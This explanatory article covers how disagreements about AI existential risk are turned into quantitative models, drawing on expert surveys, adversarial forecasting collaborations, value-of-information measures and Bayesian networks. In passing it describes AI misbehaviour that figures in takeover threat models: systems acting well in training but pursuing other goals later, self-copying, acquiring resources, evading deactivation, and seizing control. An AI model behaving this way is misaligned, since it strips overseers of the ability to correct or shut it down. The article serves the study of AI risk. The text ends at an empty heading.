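# Turning disagreements about AI risk into quantitative models: benefits, limits and false precision

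## The disagreement about AI risk and what a model of it contains

People who study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how likely it is to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Some put the chance well under 1%, while others think the outcome is close to certain. The informal name for such an estimate is p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Since 2017, some researchers have tried to make the dispute more tractable by building quantitative models. They split the main question into smaller ones, estimate a number for each, and combine the numbers by a stated rule into an overall answer. Critics reply that the inputs are guesses, and that calculating with them makes the result look better founded than it is.

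*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts the catastrophes in dispute by cause into misuse, misalignment and systemic risk. In misuse, people deliberately use AI to do harm, for instance by designing a new pathogen. In misalignment, the system pursues something its makers did not intend, and it may behave well throughout training but differently once it is capable of acting on other goals. Systemic risk can arise without malicious users or a faulty system: power may concentrate among the few who control AI, or people may rely on it for so much of their thinking that they can no longer do without it. The paper also grades risks by severity. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that affects roughly a tenth of the world's population and from which recovery is possible, and an existential risk as one from which it is not. Its existential category is somewhat wider than the definition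 above, because it includes anything that permanently keeps civilization from reaching its potential.

### How far apart the estimates are

The research group AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, ran its fourth round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. It asked researchers how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that a quarter of the answers were 1% or lower and a quarter were 25% or higher, including some at 100%. Even within the middle half of answers, then, the highest estimate was 25 times the lowest. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence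 at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of 1,321 answers in the 2023 round ranged from 0% to 70%.

These figures describe people who publish at the main machine-learning venues and who answer surveys. About one in ten of the people AI Impacts invited replied. The group thinks researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less, are probably under-represented.

Estimates that individuals give in public are harder to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of extinction above 10% within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% and named no period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These figures don't show who is most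 alarmed, because each man answered a different question. People also tend to lose the conditions when they repeat the estimates. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Hubinger's sentence correctly but shortly afterwards gives his deadline as 2030, although a decade from September 2026 ends in 2036.

The meaning of "catastrophe" also varies. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of them, the experts judged catastrophic harm at least 10% likely within five years if present trends continue. Catastrophic harm meant harm on the scale of a million deaths or a loss of 100 billion dollars. A person could therefore accept every one of these estimates, which sound far more alarming than the AI Impacts median, and still put the chance of extinction near zero.

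### Probabilities, parameters and structure

A subjective probability is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly a person expects something. A wedding guest might give the marriage a 0.7 chance of lasting, even though this couple will marry only once and no table of frequencies covers them. Estimates of existential catastrophe are all of this kind. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, distinguishes randomness from ignorance. Someone who rolls an ordinary die does not know which face will come up, which is randomness. If they have seen only three of the die's faces, they also do not know what the other three show, which is ignorance. Lohn holds that ignorance is the larger part of the uncertainty about AI, and that a single probability hides how much of it there is.

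A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is true. For example, a commuter is much more likely to be late for work if she has missed her bus than on an average morning. Williams's 70% is conditional on neither regulation nor a slowdown arriving, so the unconditional figure also depends on how likely that condition is and on the risk if it isn't met. Suppose a reader accepts the 70%, thinks there is a 40% chance that neither arrives, and puts the risk at 5% if at least one does. The overall figure is then 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.31, which is less than half the headline number but consistent with Williams's estimate.

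A parameter is a quantity in a model that different people can give different values. If a driver estimates her journey time by dividing the distance by her expected speed, speed is a parameter, because a more cautious passenger would enter a lower value. The model's structure is the choice of quantities and how they depend on one another, which in this case means dividing distance by speed. If the route includes a ferry with a long queue, that structure gives the wrong journey time whatever speed anyone enters.

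Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about three in ten of the days for which she announces a 30% chance of rain. Checking this takes many forecasts, because a single outcome is very little evidence of calibration. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, extinction can happen after a low estimate, and survival after a high one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that experts have no track record in predicting artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work), because it has not arrived before.

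### The smallest possible model

Let A be the event that AI brings about the collapse of global civilization, and let B be the event that no human being survives. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives a reason to keep the two apart. People live scattered across the planet and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, so a process that wrecks the world's institutions would need some further mechanism to kill everyone. If extinction can come only by way of collapse, then

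P(catastrophe) = P(A) × P(B given A).

Ruth, Sam and Tess are invented people who each estimate the chance of a collapse that leads to extinction. Ruth thinks collapse has a 0.2 chance and that extinction would follow half the time, so her total is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. Sam agrees with her about what would follow a collapse but thinks the collapse itself is ten times less likely, so his total is 0.01. Tess also arrives at 0.01, because she agrees with Ruth about the chance of collapse but thinks humanity would almost always survive it.

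| | P(A) | P(B given A) | P(B given not A) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Sam | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Tess | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Umar | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.092 | 0.10 |

Sam and Tess disagree tenfold about how likely AI is to bring civilization down, and tenfold in the other direction about how likely the collapse would be to kill everyone. Their totals hide this disagreement and make them look like allies against Ruth. Ruth and Sam have reason to argue about what AI systems will be able and inclined to do to power grids, finance and government. Ruth and Tess should discuss food stocks and remote islands instead, because they disagree about whether anyone would survive a collapse.

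Umar's case is different in kind. He accepts both of Sam's numbers, yet his total is Ruth's. He thinks extinction could come without a collapse beforehand, say from a pathogen that infects everyone before anybody falls ill, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* likewise allows that extinction need not pass through a stage of collapse. For Umar the formula above lacks a term. The full version is

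P(B) = P(A) × P(B given A) + P(not A) × P(B given not A),

which for him comes to 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.092, or about 0.10. He and Sam could compare their answers on A and on B given A for a week and find no disagreement at all. Their dispute is over whether those are the right questions, which makes it a dispute about structure, and a model with only two boxes to fill in has no place to record it.

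The table also omits one kind of existential catastrophe, a future in which everyone lives but nobody has a say any longer in what happens. A person may also decline to give probabilities at all. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and experts in the Nordic countries how likely AI is to cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three professors of mathematics at Chalmers University in Gothenburg answered between 60% and 80%, others called the risk low and the evidence for it very weak, and a third group replied that far too little is known for any estimate. Entering 0.5 for that third group, or leaving them out of the average, would misrepresent their answer.

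Real gaps rarely sit on one factor alone. Ratios multiply, so a tenfold difference in the total could come from a difference of about 3.2 on each factor, and neither would look dramatic by itself. Lohn cites a study in which a "concerned" group put the chance of catastrophe at 0.25 and a group of "skeptics" at 0.001, a gap of 250 times. Spread evenly over two factors, that is still a gap of almost 16 on each. (Lohn calls the outcome "existential catastrophe" in one passage and "extinction" in another, and the two-factor model above fits only the second.)

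We can also infer more about a person's reasons from an estimate of 0.25 than from one of 0.001. A product of two probabilities can't exceed the smaller of them, so anyone who multiplies P(A) by P(B given A) and gets 0.25 must put both at 0.25 or more. Someone who gets 0.001 might think collapse nearly certain and extinction after it almost impossible, or the reverse, or think both merely unlikely. Anyone who wants to know what the skeptics think therefore has to ask them about each probability.

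### What modellers and critics claim

People who build such models claim four main benefits for them. Writing down numbers exposes assumptions that a verbal argument can leave unstated. Comparing people's numbers shows where they disagree, as it did for Ruth and Tess. Funders can then direct research to the questions whose answers would change the total most, and officials can compare policy options under the same assumptions. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) expresses much of this hope. Its summary describes software that can incorporate probability estimates to help people explore the debate, plan and make decisions, with the aim of improving discussion.

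Critics answer that there are no data to put into such a model. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, treats the figure as a made-up number that has suddenly become mainstream, and Shendruk objects that a percentage makes a claim with no data behind it seem scientific and authoritative. Experts also disagree about which questions belong in a model, so its structure is a matter of opinion too. Nobody can check the result, and Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says in Vesti.bg's *Наистина ли изкуственият интелект ще убие всички ни?* that scientific claims must be refutable to differ from religious ones.

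### A short chronology

In 2017, Seth Baum, Anthony Barrett and Roman Yampolskiy produced the first explicit model of an expert dispute in this field. They took a published disagreement between Nick Bostrom and Ben Goertzel, two writers on superintelligence, and expressed it as a disagreement over the parameters of a risk model. In 2019, Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew a diagram, without probabilities, of the cruxes in the debate. A crux is a question whose answer would substantially change someone's view of the main dispute. The MTAIR project built on this diagram and published a much larger map in 2022, along with software that could hold numbers.

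The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith split one route to catastrophe into stages and multiplied their probabilities, in an estimate he circulated in 2021 and revised in 2022. In 2022, forecasters and specialists also debated their estimates in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and their final estimates of the risk from AI differed roughly tenfold. In the adversarial collaborations of 2023 and 2024, people from opposite camps worked together to find out what explained that gap. Lohn's figures of 0.25 and 0.001 come from this work. In 2025 several groups analysed more specific harms from AI, using methods with which engineers in industries such as nuclear power trace the steps of an accident.

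By 2026 part of the discussion had moved to whether probability is the right way to express the risk. Lohn's brief, published in May, recommends that policymakers keep asking experts for probabilities, and also ask them how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not.

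## Finding out what the disagreement is about

Ruth and Sam, two of the invented estimators in the previous section, could argue usefully because they accepted the same model and entered different numbers. Umar objected to the model itself. In a real dispute, a modeller first has to find out what people disagree about. If they disagree about parameters, they can use a shared model to see where and by how much they differ. But people who mean different things by "catastrophe", or who want different things, could agree on every probability and still disagree.

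### What a number can represent

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, sort the premises of an argument into five types: current facts, forecasts, causal beliefs, definitions and values. They illustrate the types with Lex Fridman's separate podcast interviews of two computer scientists. Yann LeCun thinks that people overstate AI's catastrophic risks and that gradual development and countermeasures can manage them. Roman Yampolskiy thinks that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people.

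| Type of premise | Example from the interviews | What it becomes in a model |
|---|---|---|
| Current fact | Nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely (Yampolskiy, unstated) | A measured input, or a probability if nobody has measured it |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will emerge gradually (LeCun) | A parameter |
| Causal belief | A personal AI assistant will block persuasive attacks by other AIs (LeCun) | A conditional probability, if both sides accept the link; otherwise a change of structure |
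| Definition | Permanent control of a superintelligence is like a perpetual safety machine (Yampolskiy) | A choice of which event the probability is about |
| Value | Human extinction is unacceptable (both) | Nothing in the probability; it matters when someone weighs the outcomes |

Disagreements about forecasts are easy to model. For example, LeCun could put the chance that advanced AI arrives gradually at 0.9 and Yampolskiy could put it at 0.1, and the model would show how much of their dispute this difference explains.

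Differences in causal beliefs are harder to identify. Yampolskiy holds that an existential failure allows no second chance, while LeCun thinks that many well-behaved AI systems could make a failure recoverable. If a model goes directly from "control fails" to "catastrophe", LeCun cannot enter his belief in recovery, so he can only reach the overall probability he believes in by understating the chance that control fails. The two men would then appear to disagree about that chance when they may not. Adding a step for recovery fixes this, because Yampolskiy can enter zero there. Such a change can often turn a dispute over structure into a dispute over parameters, but only if somebody notices the missing step and both sides accept the larger model.

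Two people who expect the same future can give different probabilities of catastrophe because they define the word differently. Suppose both give a 5% chance to extinction and a 10% chance to a world in which people live comfortably under AI systems they can no longer overrule. If only one of them counts the second outcome as a catastrophe, their totals are 15% and 5%, and more evidence about AI won't bring those totals together.

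### What podcast guests disagree about

Koçak and colleagues looked for these premises in nearly every episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models independently turned a summary of each guest's remarks about AI into chains of premises leading to conclusions, and a third model compared the two versions and produced the final one. The models also added premises that an argument needed but the guest had not stated. About three-quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one of these added premises.

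The result included 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The researchers paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one and dropped the 40 pairs in which both came from the same person, leaving 9,182. The models classified 7,526 of those pairs (82%) as inconsistent.

For each of these pairs, the models then looked for the incompatible claims that caused the disagreement. They separated root disagreements from those that would disappear once a root was settled. LeCun and Yampolskiy had three root disagreements: whether capabilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether other AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable, and whether the historical pattern of countermeasures applies to risks that allow no recovery. Their four other disagreements all followed from the first.

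The table gives the average composition of a pair. The figures for definitions are what remains after subtracting the other four from 100%.

| Type | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal belief | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definition | 5.5% | 4.1% |

Facts were the most common kind of premise the guests used, but their share of the roots of disagreements was only half their share of the premises. Koçak and colleagues write that opposing sides "rarely divide over current facts", which is strong wording given that almost one in five roots was about facts. Forecasts' share of the roots was more than twice their share of the premises.

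Causal beliefs make up 40% of the roots and forecasts a quarter. Forecasts fit parameters well enough, but the causal beliefs include disputes about whether a link exists as well as disputes about how strong it is. The classification doesn't separate the two, so not all of the combined two-thirds can be counted as disagreement about parameters. The researchers also listed the causal mechanisms that the guests relied on, and found 38 on one side of the existential-risk debate and 32 on the other. Some of these directly oppose each other. For example, pessimists describe a superintelligence that pursues goals with no place for humans, and some optimists reply that AI lacks the drives that would make it harmful because it is designed rather than evolved. Others describe separate routes, such as technology outpacing human oversight. A model with two or three boxes would leave out most of these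 mechanisms.

The same method gives different results for other debates. On jobs, forecasts alone made up nearly half of the roots. On AI companions, the entrepreneur Eugenia Kuyda argued that conversational AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman questioned whether relief that comes from an artificial partner counts as the good she was measuring, without contesting her measurements, so a better estimate of loneliness would not affect their dispute. Across the companionship debate, values and definitions made up a larger share of disagreements than of premises, though the sample was too small to rule out chance.

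Two doctoral students checked how well the models had extracted the arguments. They built their own chains from 30 of the summaries and then reviewed the models' chains. In the November 2025 output, at least one student was only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 chains, and the students had found arguments that the models missed. In the June 2026 output, both students accepted 196 of 200 chains without reservation and had minor reservations about the other four. This is good evidence that the models extracted the arguments well, although language models had also written the summaries the students used. The students did not check the later step, in which the models sorted disagreements by type, and the shares in the table also depend on that step.

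The study also draws on guests from one podcast, who are not a representative sample of experts, and Fridman's interviews lean toward science and technology. The 9,182 pairs are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they all come from 193 conclusions. Koçak and colleagues account for this overlap in their margins of error. The share of disagreements that are causal exceeds the share of premises that are causal by 11.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 6.4 to 16.9.

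The guests left 42.5% of their value premises unstated, so the finding that values matter little depends heavily on the premises the models filled in for them. The reasons people give in public may also differ from the ones that convinced them. Koçak and colleagues reply that their method at least counts unstated values, and that a project in which opponents questioned each other for two months also found little moral conflict.

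### Eleven skeptics and eleven concerned participants

The Forecasting Research Institute ran that project in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which the two sides agreed to represent each other's views fairly and to look for evidence that would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* in March 2024.

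The institute recruited 11 skeptics from its 2022 tournament, who had each put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1%. Nine were superforecasters, generalists selected for a strong record on short-range questions, and two were specialists. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of them. The organizers expected this group to put the risk above 10%.

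Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept the world's annual output below $1 trillion or its population below one million for at least a million years. The definition is narrower than the one this reference uses, because it excludes cases where a large population survives but has lost control of its future. One concerned participant lowered their estimate for this reason, moving some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover.

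For eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued on an online forum and met an opponent by video call every fortnight. Skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and concerned participants spent a median of 31. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. (Lohn interprets the 250-fold gap between the starting medians using measures of evidence called Belief and Plausibility.) The debate had little to do with even the concerned group's drop. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public had responded to AI since OpenAI released GPT-4 that spring.

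The medians hide a good deal of variation. By the end, the most worried skeptic put the risk at 2% and the least worried member of the concerned group put it at 2.4%. It is also not unusual for such projects to leave most opinions unchanged. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of participants in adversarial collaborations said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs. Another 24% said that nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated.

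Rosenberg and colleagues examined four possible explanations for the gap. The groups might have misunderstood each other, or they might differ in what they expect by 2030, in what they expect later, or in how they see the world more broadly.

The researchers found moderate evidence that the two sides did not misunderstand each other. In a closing survey, each side could list the other's best arguments much as the other side did. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed an exception. The concerned group argued that survival requires many things to go right, but the skeptics left this out of their account of that group's case. The concerned group did report the skeptics' opposite argument, that extinction requires many things to go wrong.

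This omission matters for a modeller because the two arguments imply different structures. Suppose a model has five steps, each with a probability of 0.7, so the chance of all five is about 0.17. The risk of extinction is about 17% if the steps are things that must all go wrong for humanity to die out, but about 83% if they are things that must all go right for it to survive. The two sides could agree on the probability of each step and still reach opposite conclusions.

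### How to measure a crux

The collaborators gathered about 250 ideas for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. To rank them, the institute needed to know how much an answer would change someone's view and how likely that answer was. Mass deaths caused by AI would alarm almost everybody, but someone who is nearly sure they won't happen by 2030 expects to learn little from waiting to find out.

In an invented example, the concerned group gives an event a 40% chance of happening by 2030, and the skeptics give it 10%.

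| | Risk now | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 20% | 29% | 14% |
| Skeptics | 0.12% | 0.48% | 0.08% |
| Gap in percentage points | 19.88 | 28.52 | 13.92 |
| Concerned estimate divided by skeptics' | 167 | 60 | 175 |

A person's present estimate should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by the probability of each. The numbers within each group therefore have to be consistent. For the concerned group, 0.4 × 29 + 0.6 × 14 = 20, and for the skeptics, 0.1 × 0.48 + 0.9 × 0.08 = 0.12.

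Whether the event would bring the two groups closer together depends on whether the gap between their estimates is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. If the event happens, the skeptics' estimate quadruples, but the gap widens by almost nine percentage points because the concerned group's estimate rises by more points. If it doesn't happen, the gap narrows by about six points, mainly because the concerned group becomes less worried. The ratio moves in the opposite direction. The concerned group's estimate starts at 167 times the skeptics', then falls to 60 times if the event happens or rises to 175 times if it doesn't.

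The two groups also expect different amounts of convergence. The concerned group, which gives the worrying outcome a 40% chance, expects the gap to average 19.8 points once the answer is known, which is almost no change. The skeptics, who give it a 10% chance, expect the gap to average 15.4 points. Each group expects its own estimate to stay the same on average, so it expects convergence only if the other group's estimate moves. The skeptics expect more convergence because they think the reassuring outcome is more likely.

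*Value of information* measures how much one person expects to learn from the answer. The uncertainty of someone who gives an event probability p can be written as

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

which is zero when the person is sure and highest at p = 0.5. If the crux has probability c, and the person's estimate would become p₁ if it happens and p₀ if it doesn't, then

value of information = H(p) − [c × H(p₁) + (1 − c) × H(p₀)].

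With logarithms to base 10, this formula reproduces the worked values in the institute's report. For the invented event it gives 0.0072 for the concerned group and 0.00016 for the skeptics, so the event looks about 44 times more informative to the concerned group. But the skeptics have far less uncertainty to remove. Learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe would be worth 0.0040 to them and 0.217 to the concerned group. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore also report each value as a percentage of the group's maximum. The invented event is worth 3.3% of the maximum to the concerned group and 4.0% to the skeptics.

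*Value of discrimination* measures how much learning the answer to a crux should reduce two people's disagreement. It is positive for a convergent crux and negative for a divergent one, which should increase the disagreement. The institute weights the two possible answers by a compromise probability, calculated from the geometric mean of the two people's odds. In the example, their odds are 2 to 3 and 1 to 9, so the compromise is about 21%. The expected gap between them is then 17.0 points, 14% less than now.

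The institute, however, measures disagreement on a logarithmic scale rather than in percentage points, arguing that a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often means more than one from 15% to 18%. Multiplying the difference between two probabilities by the difference between the logarithms of their odds reproduces the institute's main result. By that measure, the invented event closes about 20% of the gap.

### The cruxes they found

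None of the real questions came close to that. The best convergent crux concerned METR (then called ARC Evals), an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Participants forecast whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources, and evade deactivation when operating "in the wild".

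The report illustrates the question with two participants, called Blake and Yael, who were typical of pairs drawn from opposite camps. Blake, a skeptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.20%, and Yael put it at 22.9%. Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and would barely have changed that risk estimate either way. Yael gave the finding a 31.5% chance and would have changed the risk estimate to 30.5% if it came and 19.4% if it didn't. Learning the answer should close 5.35% of the gap between them on a logarithmic scale, which the report translates into a fall from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48. Averaging their gaps directly in points gives about 21.7, a fall of 4.6%. The estimates don't support more precision than "about 5%".

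Most of that convergence would come from the concerned group lowering its estimate of the risk a little if nothing were found. The median skeptic gave the finding a 1% chance, but would have raised their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it came. Rosenberg and colleagues see a general pattern in which demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would persuade skeptics whom theoretical arguments had not. The question stays open until December 31, 2030, unless an evaluator reaches the full conclusion sooner.

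Each group's top question was whether people like its own members would change their minds. The skeptics' question was whether the median superforecaster would put extinction by 2100 at 5% or more. The concerned group's was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers (people who work on making AI pursue its makers' intentions) would halve their estimates of the risk. The second question was also the strongest divergent crux. A concerned participant called Riley would have gone from 30% to 15% if the researchers became less worried and to 33.8% otherwise, while a skeptic called Claire wouldn't have changed her estimate either way. Neither expected the researchers to change their minds, so the most likely result was a wider gap between Riley's and Claire's estimates.

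Learning the answers to some popular questions would not have changed the risk estimate of the median member of either group. These included whether the US economy would grow by an average of 4% a year until 2030 and whether the US government would require tests before companies deploy AI. In Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, the published data and code for the project, a participant called Eve gave a 15% chance to a cyberattack that killed or injured at least a hundred people. She put the risk of catastrophe at 3% whether or not the attack occurred, so it isn't a crux for her, even though it is uncertain and serious.

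Mathematically, no question about the next few years could have closed most of the gap. A skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%. If the answer to one question would settle the whole dispute, and both sides agreed how likely each answer was, their present estimates would already be close. The institute also allows that better questions may exist that its participants didn't find.

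The wording of the questions may also have hidden some cruxes. Both groups thought it important whether AI systems will tend to seek resources and avoid shutdown whatever their final goals (instrumental convergence). Yet a question about whether researchers would publish four peer-reviewed examples of this tendency had no value to the median member of either group. One participant thought such examples would be easy to produce, and another said the answer depended almost entirely on who was judging. The skeptic called James objected to the METR question because a model might meet the question's three conditions "only barely", because the conditions didn't require the AI to harm anyone, and because a positive finding would probably lead people to strengthen their safeguards.

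A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on the discussion site LessWrong raised a more technical complaint. The reader argued that, for advanced models that depend on specialized hardware, one of the listed criteria is much harder to meet than the others and would take a team of human engineers.

The estimates were sensitive to how the institute asked. It asked participants the METR question twice, in very slightly different words, giving them about ten minutes in one version and about an hour in the other. The concerned group's median chance of a positive finding was 40% in the ten-minute version and 25% in the hour-long one. That 15-point difference is far larger than the shift most of the cruxes were supposed to produce.

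Participants could also read the conditional questions in two ways. When asked for the risk of catastrophe if governments regulate AI, one person might consider only the effect of the regulation. Another might reason that governments would act only if AI had already become frightening, and so give a higher estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues think that most participants reasoned in the second way, so their answers don't show whether they think regulation helps.

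The same problem affects forecasts about the economy. The concerned group put the chance of a year of world economic growth above 15% by 2070 at 43%, and the skeptics put it at 2%. But across both groups, ten people said such growth would raise the risk of catastrophe, eight said it would lower it and four said it would make no difference. Some took it as a sign that people can control powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI is near. A model could include both forecasts, but its users would still disagree about whether such growth should raise or lower the estimated risk.

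The institute did not ask what participants would think if several surprising events happened together. A companion project, *Conditional Trees*, came closer to doing so. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters and produced 75 forecasting questions whose answers would substantially change the participants' views. They then assessed the value of information that each question provides about AI-caused extinction by 2100. In a conditional tree, each answer leads to a further question, so an expert can say what would matter once an earlier event has occurred. Scoring each crux separately can't show that a test result that means little today might be decisive in a world where AI systems already write and deploy other AI systems.

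### Longer horizons and different outlooks

The groups' forecasts were much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms. These included extinction, a halving of the human population, and average well-being falling below 4 on a 10-point scale because of AI. The table gives each group's median probability that at least one of these harms would occur.

| Period | Concerned | Skeptics |
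|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Whole period | 40% | 30% |

(Medians of separate answers need not add up, which is why the skeptics' first three figures come to about 40%.)

80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights this result, saying that even some skeptics see a real chance of a catastrophe within a thousand years. The result shows that much of the dispute is about timing, but not that the groups nearly agree about extinction, because the wider question also counts outcomes that everyone survives. When the institute asked about AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100, the median was 12% among concerned participants and 0.02% among skeptics. The groups also disagree about whether AI will kill most people, not just about whether a few people would survive somewhere remote.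 The median concerned participant gave a 32% chance that AI kills more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the median skeptic gave 1%.

The forecasts of AI progress suggest that the dispute is largely about what happens after powerful AI exists. The skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI will outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. A model with only this parameter would show almost no disagreement. But the concerned group's median forecast for when AI will displace humans as the main force that determines the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics argued that the few remaining kinds of mental work may be important, that physical abilities will lag behind mental ones, and that people may choose not to deploy powerful systems widely. They gave a 20.4% chance that powerful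 AI will be developed but not widely deployed by 2100, against 4% for the concerned group. To represent the dispute, a modeller would need to include several steps between the development of powerful AI and its effects.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the gap to broader differences in outlook. The skeptics tended to start by assuming that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived, and expected people to be in a similar position once AI is much more capable than humans. The concerned participants were also more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments, which the skeptics thought were a poor guide to the future.

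Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum questioned whether this last difference is a matter of worldview. One pointed out that nobody knows whether the concerned participants trust long arguments on other subjects. If they trust them only about AI risk, they may be making an exception for a conclusion they are already attached to. Another suggested that the difference comes from the position each side has to defend. People who doubt that something unprecedented will happen can point to the historical record, but those who expect it have to explain why the record will no longer be a good guide, which usually takes several steps. On this view, the two groups might swap styles of argument on a subject where the skeptics were the ones expecting a break with the past.

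A third commenter accepted this explanation but denied that it helps the concerned side. They wrote that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade careful people with good forecasting records is strong evidence against one. The strength of this objection depends on whether people who forecast well on questions that resolve within a year or two also forecast well about the year 2100. The institute lists as an open question whether the same difference would appear in other debates. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by giving the same 22 people an unrelated multi-step argument.

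## Drawing the structure of the argument

Both sides in the Forecasting Research Institute's project argued from sequences of events in which many things had to go right or wrong. To compare such arguments, a modeller has to turn the prose into a diagram and then a calculation. The modeller chooses which claims to include and how to connect them, and people who later enter their numbers can only express the disagreements that those choices allow.

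### From a sentence to a calculation

Suppose a columnist writes that competition between AI companies will lead one of them to release a dangerous system, and that governments caught up in the same race won't be ready to stop it. A modeller would list the separate claims and draw an arrow from one claim to another wherever the first affects how likely the second is. Each claim also needs a definition so precise that someone who could see the future would be able to call it true or false. "Competition is intense" is too vague. The columnist's claims might become:

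- R (race): in 2035, no agreement limits how fast the leading companies develop AI.
- D (dangerous release): between 2035 and 2040, a company releases an AI system that tries to take control from people.
- F (failure to prepare): until 2040, governments have no tested way to shut such a system down.

Arrows run from R to D and from R to F, because a race makes both more likely. A catastrophe occurs if D and F are both true. The last step is to attach probabilities. Suppose R has a probability of 0.5, and the probabilities of D and F depend on R as follows.

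| | If there is a race | If there isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of D | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Chance of F | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The risk is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.13.

Engineers often use a simpler diagram called a fault tree. It starts with the failure at the top and works back to its causes through AND gates, where every cause must occur, and OR gates, where one is enough. In this example, D and F would meet at an AND gate. Averaged over both columns of the table, D has a 0.25 chance and F has a 0.4 chance, and multiplying them gives 0.10. This is too low because multiplying treats D and F as unrelated, when a race would make both more likely. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) says fault trees make causes easy to follow but handle some things badly, including shared causes and feedback.

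The diagram with R in it is a Bayesian network. As *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) explains, each node has a table of probabilities that depends only on the nodes with arrows pointing into it. People can also use the network to reason backwards from evidence. If a company does release a dangerous system, the chance that there was a race rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the chance that governments are unprepared rises from 0.40 to 0.52. In this network, preventing the release would not make governments better prepared, because D has no effect on F.

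An influence diagram adds decisions and objectives. Suppose governments could negotiate an agreement that cut the chance of a race to 0.2. The risk would fall to 0.2 × 0.24 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.064, about half its earlier value, and the governments could weigh that reduction against what they would give up for the agreement.

Bayesian networks become hard to fill in as they grow. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) lists this and the computing effort that large networks require as the method's two main limits. A yes-or-no node with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities, and one with ten causes needs 1,024. The arrows also can't form a loop. If a race produces more capable systems, which then intensify the race, the modeller has to split each node into several, one for each period.

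### Bostrom and Goertzel in a fault tree

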